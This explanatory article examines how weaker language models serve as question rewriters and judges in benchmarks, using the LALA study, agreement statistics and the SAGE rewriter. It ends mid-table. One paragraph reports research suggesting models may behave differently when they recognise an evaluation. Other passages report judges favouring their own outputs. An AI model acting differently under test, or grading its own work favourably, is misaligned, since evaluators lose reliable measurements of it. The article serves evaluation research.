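# Weaker language models as question rewriters and judges: how far their evaluations can be trusted

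## How does one language model test another?

A language model is a program that generates text. Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions on which each model earns a score. A few lines of code can grade a multiple-choice test. Written answers are harder to grade because a correct explanation can take many forms, and having people read thousands of them is slow and expensive, so evaluators now often use a second language model to grade them. Many also use a model to reword the questions first, because a published question may have entered the tested model's training data and because a score that holds for only one phrasing is a poor measure of ability.

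The practice took its present form in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. They had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. GPT-4 was also the strongest of the six chatbots tested, but today the grading model is often less capable than the model it grades.

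### One question from start to score

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) contains 236 questions collected from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. In one question about a joke, Rob is in a bar with Jane, wearing a bright blue funky shirt, and gives her a gardener's phone number from memory. As she writes it down, she asks where he got "this number". He replies that he picked it up in a vintage shop that morning, and they both laugh. They laugh because "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing, and Rob answers as if she had asked about his shirt.

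Each question came with an ideal answer from its author. This reference answer is accepted as correct, so a flaw in it affects every later step. Another LALA question involves the reply "Drop the lore man", which can mean either "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out". Full credit requires both readings. If the author had noticed only one, a response that gave both would have looked worse than a response that gave only that one.

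The next model, the rewriter, turns the original question into new versions, or variants, meant to test the same thing. Foster and colleagues used Qwen3 14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write nearly all of the 2,131 variants, up to ten per question. They told it to change the wording but keep the meaning and the expected answer. A rewrite of the joke could easily lose its meaning. If a rewriter changes "this number" to "this phone number", the pun is gone, yet the question still reads well and the reference answer still mentions a shirt. Cutting the shirt as an incidental detail would also ruin the pun.

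A validator, which may be a model or a simple rule, decides whether a variant is usable. A lax validator lets broken questions into the test, while a strict one also rejects good variants. Those rejections are probably not random, since questions that depend on exact wording are the hardest to reword. Foster and colleagues had to leave 14 of the 236 questions out of this part of their study because none of the 14 had an acceptable variant.

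The variant then goes to the system under test, the model whose ability the evaluation is meant to measure. Here, that was OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. It answered that Rob had bought a vinyl record and that Jane had written down the number of a track on it, a song about a gardener. The question mentions no record or song. Tests are meant to find wrong answers like this, but some failures have little to do with the skill being tested. Another system, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, returned no readable text for 757 of its 2,131 variants, and each of those was scored as zero.

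Finally, a judge model grades the answer. LALA used two judges, Qwen3 14B again and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Both received the reference answer and a rubric (written scoring criteria) that covered completeness, accuracy and relevance on a scale from 0 to 2. Qwen gave the vinyl-record answer full marks, commenting that it "fully covers the ideal response". Sol gave it zero because it left out the shirt.

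Foster and colleagues averaged the grades over the variants of each question, then over the questions, and converted the result to a percentage. If a question has ten variants, grading one answer 2 instead of 0 adds 10 percentage points to that question's result, but less than 0.05 points to the system's total over the 222 questions that remained. Isolated mistakes therefore have little effect on the total, but averaging does not remove mistakes that consistently favour one system or one style of answer.

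### What "weaker" means

A judge is weaker than the system it tests if it is worse at the task in question. Size is a poor guide to ability. In LALA, human graders gave Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a higher score than DeepSeek models with 671 billion. General reputation is not a much better guide, because answering a question and grading an answer are different tasks.

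Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of expert-written questions at the edge of academic knowledge. GPT-4o answered only 2.7% of them correctly when the exam came out in early 2025, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Yet the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) used GPT-4o to grade other models' answers to the same exam until August 2026. Grading was easier than answering because the judge had the reference answer and only needed to check whether the other model's answer matched it. When the company replaced GPT-4o and two other judges with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, most systems' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point. The index averages the exam with other tests, so this is only indirect evidence that GPT-4o had graded the exam well.

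Claude Fable 5, a far stronger model than GPT-4o, scored 55.5% on the exam, according to Artificial Analysis. Without reference answers, it would be grading many questions that it cannot solve itself.

A model that can solve a problem may still grade answers to it incorrectly. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. Some of these were elementary problems that GPT-4 solved when given only the question, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it.

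So researchers have to check that a judge is good enough for each task. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges on several sets of human-labelled answers. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, and twentieth on *JudgeBench* (2024), where they record which answer is correct.

### Three grading formats

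Zheng and colleagues distinguished three ways of putting an answer before a judge, and all of them remain in use.

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. This takes little computation because the number of gradings grows only in proportion to the number of systems. But the meaning of a score depends entirely on how the judge interprets the instructions, and another judge may apply them more leniently, so scores from different judges are hard to compare.

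In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie, so it needs no absolute standard. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and 17 systems make 136 pairs. The order of the two answers can also sway the verdict. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% for closely matched systems to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so the format works best when the difference is large and a judge is least needed.

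Matching an answer against a reference is easiest for the judge when the reference is short, such as a number or a name, and harder when it is a paragraph of interpretation, as Qwen's grade for the vinyl record shows. Some tests combine formats, as when LALA's judges scored a single answer with the reference answer beside it.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the company's current tests, which include each format. GPT-5.6 Luna checks answers to a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam against the reference answers. For professional tasks such as preparing documents, a judge drawn from a panel of three compares two submissions without being told which model made each. For questions about long PDF documents, Luna passes or fails each answer on one criterion at a time.

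### Consistent and wrong

An evaluation is reliable if the same answer gets the same score when the grading is repeated or the judge is changed. It is valid if the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) write in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that random error harms reliability and systematic error harms validity. Repeating the grading exposes only random error. For example, a judge that passed every answer would give the same scores each time, but those scores would not separate good answers from bad ones.

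Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this defect in a real judge, Qwen 3 8B. When they ran it several times over the same pairs of answers, its verdicts were almost identical, with a repeatability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. They also showed it every pair in both orders, so a judge that based its choices only on content should have chosen the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from half by 19 percentage points, the largest bias of the 21 judges, which shows that it was repeating a preference for a position on the page. High repeatability is unsurprising here anyway, because Norman and colleagues ran every judge at the setting that makes a model choose its most likely output each time.

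### Measuring agreement

The usual way to check a judge is to have people grade some of the same answers and compare the verdicts. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers on which the two verdicts match. But two graders who both pass most answers will often agree by chance. Suppose a judge and a human each grade 100 answers, as follows.

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
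|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers out of 100. But if each had handed out 80 passes at random, both would have passed an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would have failed it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Chance alone would give 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the graders covered:

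κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa rather than the raw percentage of agreement as the main figure for a judge.

Kappa varies with the grading scale as well as with the judge. *RECITE* (2026), a study of revisions to eligibility criteria, compared GPT-4o's grades with those of ten experts. It reports a kappa of 0.694 on a scale from 0 to 4, using a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. For pass-or-fail grades, kappa was 0.292, with a margin of error almost as large.

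Evaluators use two rates to see which way a judge errs, since percent agreement and kappa don't show this. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes. If the human in the table is right every time, the judge's true positive rate is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and its false positive rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The judge and the human still report the same overall score of 80%, because the judge passed ten wrong answers and failed ten correct ones. On a weaker system, with more wrong answers, the same judge would report too high a score.

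Evaluators can also check these rates with answers they already know to be right or wrong. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) did this with trivia questions and gave the judges the reference answers. Some judges failed answers that copied a reference answer word for word, and some passed answers consisting only of "Yes" or "Sure".

Often a test is meant to show which system is better, and the exact scores matter less. Rank correlation measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the systems, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for an identical order. The most common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. If two graders rank five systems and disagree only about which of two neighbours comes first, the result is 0.9. A judge that is too harsh or too lenient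 with every system alike can do well on this measure and badly on the others. Thakur and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a small model, agreed only moderately with humans on individual answers (0.66 on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa) but ranked nine systems in nearly the same order as humans did, with a correlation of 0.98. Rank correlation overstates a judge's ability when the systems are far apart in quality, since even a crude grader can tell a very good system from a very bad one.

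These comparisons treat the human verdict as correct, which is safer for some tasks than for others. On Thakur and colleagues' trivia questions, individual graders agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. By contrast, *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a computing education study in which Messer and colleagues found near-zero agreement among 28 graders who shared a rubric. Those graders were also inconsistent when they regraded work they had already graded. A low kappa between a model and graders like these could come from the model's errors or the graders'.

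### Why evaluators use weaker models

The obvious reason to use a weaker model as a judge is its lower price. Norman and colleagues give April 2026 list prices of $5.00 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.15 for GPT-4o-mini. The difference adds up because grading takes many calls. Artificial Analysis' test on PDF documents has 1,275 criteria and gives every system five attempts, so testing one system takes 6,375 calls to the judge. In LALA, the human assessors gave 4,012 scores, while each of the two judges graded 36,227 responses.

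Some evaluators want a judge with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A downloaded copy stays the same, so other researchers can repeat the grading years later. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes change the models they host without notice. An earlier score may then have come from what is in effect a different judge.

A judge's independence from the system under test also matters. Chehbouni and colleagues review evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family, and that the problem worsens when a judge is closely related to the model that generated a system's training data. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis draws some of its judges from panels of three models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A weaker judge from an unrelated developer may be fairer than a stronger one related to the system, but a small model from the same developer can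 still share the same preferences.

Weaker judges may be unavoidable for the newest systems, because the model that is best at a task can be graded only by weaker models or by itself. This was already the case in LALA, where human assessors gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 72.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two judges, 59.9%.

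## What happened when one small model both rewrote the questions and graded the answers?

In LALA, Qwen3 14B wrote the question variants and then graded the answers to them. Foster and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of linguistic and literary analysis language models can do, and how much of that ability comes from post-training, the later training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions. Weak judges were not the subject of the study, but people also graded the same 17 systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the same answers as Qwen, so we can see where the small model went wrong and how much it mattered.

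### Two runs of the same test

Each system first answered the 236 questions as the experts had written them, and human assessors graded the answers. Each system then answered the 2,131 variants, and Qwen and Sol each graded all 36,227 responses.

The two judges graded the same answers using the same ideal answers and rubrics, so any difference between their grades comes from the judges themselves. Comparing either judge with the humans is harder, because the wording of the question, the system's answer and the grader all changed between the first run and the second. A drop in a system's score could come from a badly reworded question as easily as from a strict judge.

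### Two variants that changed the question

One question asked for a "Miltonic sonnet", a particular verse form, and the grading took its structural features into account. One variant asked instead for a "sonnet inspired by Milton". A system could follow that instruction by imitating Milton's style in another sonnet form, and then lose marks for not using a form that the variant never requested.

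In the other example, the question's author had altered a passage by the philosopher Immanuel Kant to include the word "genome". In the ideal answer, the system would notice that the word did not belong there because it did not exist in Kant's lifetime. One variant added a question about the conditions for being a "natural purpose", one of Kant's concepts. A system that answers the added question directly will explain the concept and may never mention the word "genome".

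Qwen presumably wrote both variants, since it wrote nearly all of them. Foster and colleagues report that both passed "the automatic checks without warnings", but their paper does not describe the checks. They modelled the second run on the method in *ReliableEval*, where Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) assume that variants keep their meaning and describe no test of whether they do. The two examples therefore show that some screening process accepted bad variants, but not whether that process used a model or a simple rule.

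It is also unclear whether Sol could have detected the changes that the process missed. Sol graded answers to the altered questions against the original, unchanged ideal answers, and Foster and colleagues do not report asking it to compare any variant with its original. A judge can grade an answer to a bad question without objecting to the question if it is not asked to check. Testing this would have taken only 2,131 comparisons, which is little work next to the grading.

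The scores don't clearly show how much harm the two variants did. On the Kant question, the 17 systems averaged 50% with the human assessors and 19% with Sol, as one would expect if the rewording had drawn them away from the word "genome". But Qwen gave the same answers 42%, so much of the drop depends on the grader. On the sonnet question, the average rose from 21% with the humans to 37% with Sol and 30% with Qwen. These averages cover every variant of each question, and Foster and colleagues identify only one faulty variant of each. They present the two as examples and don't say how many others they found, so the share of faulty variants among the 2,131 is unknown.

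Faulty variants may have done little damage to the ranking, because all 17 systems received the same variants, and a rewording that made a question harder usually made it harder for all of them. Some variants could still affect systems unequally. A system that tends to point out oddities unprompted would lose less from the added Kant question than one that answers only what it is asked. But Sol's ranking of the systems on the variants almost matched the human ranking on the original questions, which would be unlikely if bad rewrites had changed the order much.

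### How the judges ranked the systems

Sol's ranking matched the humans' for 13 of the 17 systems and differed by at most two places for the rest. The two rankings put 132 of the 136 possible pairs of systems in the same order. Qwen's ranking was much further from the humans'.

| | Humans | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with humans | – | 0.988 | 0.819 |
| Mean score, all systems | 39.7% | 33.4% | 41.5% |
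| Rank of GPT-OSS 120B | 11th | 11th | 2nd |
| Rank of Gemma 4 31B | 4th | 4th | 9th |

An evaluator who compared only mean scores would choose the wrong judge. Qwen's mean was within two points of the humans', while Sol's was about six points too low. But Sol was fairly evenly strict, which lowers the mean without changing the order of the scores. Qwen was too generous on some questions and too harsh on others, and these errors partly cancelled out in its mean. On one question about sentence structure and argument, the humans and Sol both averaged 41%, while Qwen averaged 74%. On a question in modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity), the humans and Sol both averaged 76%, while Qwen averaged only 54%.

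Two systems account for most of the disagreement between Qwen's ranking and the human one. Spearman's formula adds up the squared differences in rank, so one large displacement counts for more than several small ones. For 17 systems, a correlation of 0.819 corresponds to a total of 148. GPT-OSS 120B, which Qwen placed nine ranks too high, contributes 81 of that, and Gemma 4 31B, which it placed five ranks too low, contributes 25, so together they make up 72% of the total. Part of the rest comes from other systems moving down to make room for GPT-OSS. Qwen agreed with the humans that Claude Fable 5 was best, which would be enough for an evaluator who only wanted to find the top system, but its second choice, GPT-OSS 120B, was eleventh in the human ranking.

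Even so, Qwen's correlation of 0.819 overstates how well it agreed with the human assessors. Two of the 17 systems were base models, which the humans scored below 3% and every judge ranked last. Including such easy cases raises any judge's correlation without testing the judge much. When Foster and colleagues left them out, Sol's correlation with the humans fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. They don't report the equivalent figure for Qwen, but the same calculation gives about 0.74.

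Sol had a fault of its own that a rank correlation cannot show. The study's main finding is the gap between base models and their post-trained versions, and this gap was smaller when Sol graded. For Ministral 3 14B, the gap between the base model and the instruction-tuned version was 32.4 points with the human graders and 20.4 with Sol. For DeepSeek V3, it was 37.8 points with the humans and 26.6 with Sol. Sol scored the base models higher than the humans had and the post-trained models lower, which kept the order the same but reduced the gaps by roughly a third. Some of this may come from the answers, which were different in the two runs. Still, the two sets of grades give noticeably different estimates of how much post-training helps.

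### The joke about the number

Qwen gave the vinyl-record answer full marks and Sol gave it zero, even though Qwen had everything it needed to grade the answer correctly. The answer came from GPT-OSS 120B, the system that Qwen overrated most.

The ideal answer explains a double meaning about Rob's shirt. GPT-OSS gave a different double meaning and mentioned a record and a song that do not appear in the story. To catch these errors, a judge has to compare the response with both the ideal answer and the story. Qwen praised the response for explaining a double meaning that involved a track number and a telephone number. It apparently gave credit because the response, like the ideal answer, described a pun on "number".

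No human graded this response. The human assessors graded GPT-OSS on the original version of the joke, where it returned a blank and got a zero. The evidence against Qwen's grade is therefore the ideal answer, which is clear enough here to show that the grade was wrong.

The joke is also an extreme case, since one judge gave 0 and the other 2 on only 0.6% of responses, or a little over 200 of the 36,227. The two judges gave the same score to 66.5% of responses. That figure includes 860 missing outputs that automatically received zero from both judges, but leaving them out lowers it by less than a percentage point. Qwen gave the higher score on 24.7% of responses and the lower one on 8.8%, and the most common disagreement was partial credit from Qwen where Sol gave none. Weighted kappa, which here counts a two-point disagreement as four times as serious as a one-point disagreement, was 0.582.

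A one-point error on a scale from 0 to 2 is half of the available credit. Qwen also gave some systems considerably more extra credit than others.

The extra credit may have come from mistaking relevance for correctness. When Sol graded the literary questions on separate parts of the rubric, it gave the systems 84% for relevance, 37% for accuracy and 28% for covering the ideal answer. Most answers were on topic but incomplete, so a judge that confused relevance with correctness would give some credit to nearly all of them.

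A question about *Hamlet* fits this explanation. It presented the famous soliloquy rewritten as a chatbot's reply, and a good answer had to explain how the rewriting changed the meaning and parodied the original. The human assessors gave all 17 systems zero. Of the 170 answers to the variants, Sol gave zero to 168 and partial credit to two, while Qwen's average for the same answers was 28.5%. Sol had itself failed the question in the first run, when it took the passage for a possible expression of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. It could still grade the question strictly, but a question that everyone fails is easy for a strict judge to grade.

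Foster and colleagues suggest that Qwen's linguistic and reasoning abilities may have been too weak for some of these judgments, which fits the JudgeBench finding that models judge answers to hard problems about as well as they solve the problems themselves. They also note that roughly 50 of the ideal answers were each only one of several acceptable answers, so for these the judges had to work from the question itself and use more of their own judgment. They think this may be why Qwen, and to a lesser extent Sol, slightly favoured answers from its own model, but it does not explain the grade for the joke.

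### Agreement on single questions

Sol's rankings of whole systems matched the humans' almost perfectly, but the agreement was weaker in finer comparisons. Across the benchmark's 27 subject categories, the rank correlation between Sol and the humans was 0.878. When Foster and colleagues compared each system's score on each question, the Pearson correlation was only 0.619. These scores differed by an average of 0.42 on the 0-to-2 scale, and by at least one point in about a fifth of cases. Sol was therefore good enough to rank these 17 systems, but its grade on any one question was a poor guide to the human grade.

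Some of these gaps are too large to blame on a weak judge. On the question about the reply "Drop the lore man", which required both possible readings for full credit, the systems received an average of 12% from the humans, 44% from Sol and 36% from Qwen. The reworded versions may have made the ambiguity easier to spot, or both judges may have given credit for a single reading. On a question about literary interpretation, the average was 88% from the humans, 2% from Sol and 5% from Qwen. When a weak judge and a strong one agree with each other and differ this much from the humans, it is reasonable to suspect the variants, the answers to them or the human grades before the judges. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

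Foster and colleagues acknowledge that having humans and Sol grade the same answers would show how much of their disagreement comes from scoring. The easiest way to do this would be to have Sol grade the 4,012 answers that people had already graded, about a ninth of the number it graded in the second run. Subtracting the disagreement due to scoring from the total would also show how much difference the rewording made.

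It would still be unclear how much disagreement is normal, because each answer had only one human score. If two literary scholars would also differ by a full point on a fifth of these questions, Sol is doing as well as anyone could expect, but if they would hardly ever differ, it is making a lot of mistakes. For the same reason, the margin of error in the table's human column is unknown.

### Names, self-grading and blank answers

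The human assessors could see which model had written each answer, and Sol's instructions included the model's name in a record identifier. Knowing that an answer came from Claude Fable 5 or from a base model could bias a grader's score. If the names biased the humans and Sol in the same direction, their rankings would agree more closely than the answers alone justified. Foster and colleagues propose hiding the names in future. Until someone does, 0.988 is best treated as an upper estimate of how well Sol reproduced human judgment.

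Sol also graded its own answers. The humans ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview second, at 64.4%, and Sol third, at 59.9%. Sol ranked itself second, at 56.0%, and Gemini third, at 52.9%. It gave all of the humans' top five systems lower scores than the humans did, by 3.9 points for itself and by 9.5 to 11.5 points for the other four. That looks like self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, although Sol may also have given better answers in the second run than in the first. The difference would matter a great deal in a comparison between two leading systems, which is where evaluators most often need a judge.

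Missing outputs affected the results independently of either judge, because a blank counted as zero whether the system had failed to produce text or a safety filter had blocked it. The filter on Claude Fable 5 blocked every variant of three questions, including the altered Kant passage. Fable still came first, and when Foster and colleagues recalculated the human scores using only questions that every system had answered, no score changed by more than 1.3 points.

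In the second run the effect was larger for Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, which lost more than a third of its responses. With the failures counted as zero, Sol gave it 19.3% and its sibling, Ministral 3 14B Instruct, 27.9%. With the failures left out, Reasoning scored 29.8% and Instruct 28.3% on the 199 questions where Reasoning produced at least one readable answer. The human assessors, who had no blank responses from Reasoning, had put Instruct five points ahead. So for this pair, Sol agreed with the humans only when hundreds of unreadable responses, which it never judged, were counted as zero.

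## Can a small model write valid variants of a question?

A system's score depends partly on wording that has nothing to do with the skill under test. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark of multi-document tasks, cites studies in which scores, and even the systems' rankings, changed when researchers replaced "term" with "word" in the instructions, or spaces with new lines. Many evaluators write variants of a question to measure this sensitivity.

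In *Inference-Time Decontamination*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested rewriting as a way to replace questions that have leaked into training data. To simulate a leak, they trained Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, on half of the test questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 12.6% to 40.1%, compared with 18.6% on the unseen half. GPT-4 then rewrote the questions that a detector had flagged as leaked, and accuracy on the leaked half fell to 30.9%. Rewriting removed less than half of the advantage gained from seeing the questions.

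Rewriting can also make a test harder to recognise, which matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. In *Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness*, a preliminary write-up, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote competition maths problems as homework-help requests from a student, with slang and typos. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could barely tell them from ordinary chat messages. But the experimenter compared accuracy before and after rewriting on only one of the problem sets, and mistakenly left the standard test instructions attached to the rewritten problems, so it is unclear whether the problems stayed equally hard. Opus was also the stronger of the two models, so the result is a poor guide to what a weak rewriter can do.

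### What has to stay the same

The main types of variant differ in what the rewriter may change.

| Type of variant | What stays fixed | What changes | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Meaning, facts and task | Wording | Same |
| New story | Numbers and calculation | People, objects and setting | Same |
| New numbers | Method of solution | Names and values | Recomputed |
| New task type | Underlying knowledge | Form of the question and the reasoning | Usually new |

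In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) wrote new stories for GSM8K problems. For example, a problem about a spreading plague became one about a spreading rumour.

A variant with new numbers needs a new answer, which a program can usually compute. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses templates with gaps for nouns and numbers to estimate how often models fail at problems they nearly always solve. No model has to write the variants, but templates can still produce faulty problems. Singh and colleagues found one in GSM-Symbolic, a set of template-made variants of GSM8K. In that problem, a man catches six cod, but only the weights of the first, second and last are given, so nobody can work out what the whole catch is worth.

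A variant with a new task type keeps only the knowledge behind the original question. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice benchmark in which the system picks how a short passage continues. In one question, a lady bends down and grabs a barbell, and the right continuation is that she stands and lifts it over her head. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces seven types of variant for such questions, most of which change the task. In one type, the system has to say what the lady will *not* do. In another, it reads about the lift and has to work out what came before.

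A valid variant of any type must have a correct answer key. Singh and colleagues caught a variant that changed a drink from four-sixths water to 60% water, which lowers the correct answer from 14 litres of water to 13.4. A variant must also have only one correct answer, unless the key allows for more. In a published example from HellaSwag-Pro, a lady decides not to lift a barbell after all. The keyed answer is that she "swings and lands in her arms", but "pulls the barbell forward" seems at least as likely.

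The variant must test the same skill as the original, which LALA's rewrite of the Kant question failed to do. It should also be about as hard. One GSM8K problem asks how much a man earned in April without saying how many weeks to count. Specifying four weeks makes the question better but also easier.

A careful reader can usually spot a wrong answer key, a second correct answer or a change in the skill tested by comparing the variant with its original. A change in difficulty is harder to see and may show only when people or models answer both versions.

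### Estimating a score over many wordings

Even if the variants are valid, an evaluator has to decide how many to use. ReliableEval, the method LALA's second run followed, treats the wording of a test as random. Lior and colleagues use a sample of wordings to estimate how a system would score across all wordings that keep the meaning.

The evaluator first collects several rewordings and draws from them at random to make one complete version of the test. Repeating the draw gives n versions, and running the system on each gives n scores, x₁ to xₙ. The next step is to estimate the moments of these scores, the quantities that describe their distribution. The most useful are the mean and the variance:

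x̄ = Σxᵢ / n  and  s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)

The mean estimates the system's score over all wordings. The variance shows how much a score from a single wording depends on luck.

The last step is to choose n. In the simplest version of the calculation, the margin of error of the mean at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × s / √n, so a margin of m requires

n ≈ (1.96 × s / m)²

If a system's scores in a trial run have a standard deviation s of 4 percentage points, the evaluator needs about 16 versions of the test to know its mean score to within 2 points, and about 62 to know it to within 1 point. A system that is less sensitive to wording needs fewer. Lior and colleagues tested five leading models of the time and found that even GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly sensitive to wording.

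This calculation covers only random sampling error. If a rewriter makes 5% of the questions invalid in every version, a larger sample makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the error those questions cause.

### Variants from prompted models

Most evaluators prompt a general-purpose model with instructions and perhaps a few examples, without training it further. This seems to work fairly well for paraphrases. Singh and colleagues inspected 500 paraphrases of GSM8K problems and found that 14 (2.8%) had changed the problem.

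Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, had DeepSeek 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku rephrase MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's o3 flagged 1–2% of the rephrasings for changing the meaning or straying too far from the original. The researchers corrected these and manually checked about a fifth of the benchmark. Such corrections matter because the effects that variants are meant to reveal are also small. On Haiku's rephrasings, the tested models' accuracy fell by an average of 2.15%, and leaving even 1% of the questions faulty could have caused a good part of that drop. The abstract reports a larger average drop of 2.75%, which excludes models whose scores did not change significantly.

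GPT-4o mini is a better example of a weak rewriter. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had it write about 265,000 paraphrases of questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested 34 models, four of which had outscored GPT-4o mini on the original questions. Most models did worse on the paraphrases, but their ranking hardly changed. Kendall's τ (the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in reverse order) was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so the two rankings agreed on at least 95% of pairs. But the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so a moderate number of bad paraphrases would not have reordered many of them.

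Lunardi and colleagues left manual checks of the paraphrases to future work. As indirect evidence that the meaning had survived, they report that models scored the same on average on the first paraphrase of each question as on the fifth, and that their answers varied more as the number of wordings grew. Both results would also happen if GPT-4o mini spoiled the same share of questions each time. The prompt also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". This is especially worrying for HellaSwag, because its questions are unfinished passages and the system under test must choose the ending. A rewriter that followed this instruction could give the answer away or contradict it.

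Giving a problem a new story creates more chances for error. Singh and colleagues prompted five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, to write ten variants for each of 100 GSM8K problems. Some prompts supplied the original question and asked for new facts with the same numbers, while others supplied only the worked answer and asked for a question to fit it. A simple rule then rejected variants with altered numbers, and GPT-4o judged whether the original answer still looked correct. Automatic validation removed about 20% of the variants. Among 518 variants that passed every automatic step, human reviewers rejected another 3.9%. The rewriters' error rate before filtering was therefore probably well above 3.9%, though some of the variants that GPT-4o rejected may have been fine.

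Zhu and colleagues also found a rate of 3.9% when they checked GPT-4's new stories for GSM8K, but they were counting rewrites in which the answer had changed. The reference answers supplied with those rewrites were still correct.

Changing the task is harder still. For HellaSwag-Pro, Li and colleagues had Qwen-Max, then one of Alibaba's strongest models, write the variants. Some did not fit the intended type, some had several correct choices or wrong choices that were too obvious, and some described situations that made no sense. People checked all 24,260 variants, and the researchers kept 11,200 (46%). Some of the discarded variants may have been valid but surplus, since the final set has exactly seven for each of 1,600 original questions. The kept variants seem sound, since people answered 96.9% of them correctly, compared with 96.0% of the originals.

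In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions about passages from two reading benchmarks: CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. The first prompts they designed from scratch produced valid questions in only 6 of 16 cases for CondaQA and 4 of 16 for DROP. After they revised the prompts and added filters over several rounds, one of the researchers judged larger samples and found 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. When GPT-4 Turbo had to add a further reasoning step to a question, only 53.1% of the results were valid.

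These rates also depend on who is judging. When 16 language-technology researchers assessed a smaller sample, they considered 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. A rewriter's error rate is hard to interpret unless the same people also judge human-written questions.

### A small model trained for the job

*SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the human labels from HellaSwag-Pro, a project with the same lead author, as training data. Li and colleagues trained a rewriter and a validator, which they call a generator and a verifier. Both started from Qwen3 0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the larger systems they tested on the rewritten questions.

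The verifier was trained on 10,096 labelled variants. It receives the original question, the variant and the intended type. It passes only variants that meet three criteria, none of which concerns difficulty: the variant fits its type and tests the same knowledge, the answer key is correct, and no other choice is correct.

The generator's training had two stages. It first learned to imitate 5,039 variants that people had accepted. Then, for each question and type, it wrote eight candidates, and the verifier gave each one a reward r of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The training method compares each reward with the others in its group:

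A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes candidates with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If six of the eight pass, each of the six gets about +0.58 and each of the other two about −1.73. If all eight pass, they all get 0 and the generator learns nothing from them. All eight often passed, because 90.5% of variants were passing after the first stage. The second stage raised the rate to 91.8%, about seven more passes on a test set of 561.

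The reliability of these pass rates depends on the verifier, which matched the human label on 90.21% of 1,124 test variants. That is only about four percentage points better than passing every variant, because the verifier's other published scores imply that about 86% of the test variants were valid. The scores also imply that it passed 94.5% of the valid variants and roughly a third of the invalid ones, or more than 50 of about 160. Its AUC, which measures how well it separates valid variants from invalid ones on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, was 79.1.

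Verifiers with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters were both right about 89% of the time, which suggests that the training labels or the task, rather than model size, limited accuracy.

Li and colleagues also prompted Qwen2.5-Max, a far larger model, to write the same types of variant, and had their verifier grade both sets.

| Type of variant | What the rewriter does | Qwen2.5-Max, prompted | SAGE, trained |
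|---|---|---|---|
| Problem restatement | Rewords the passage and the correct choice | 98.6% | 98.8% |
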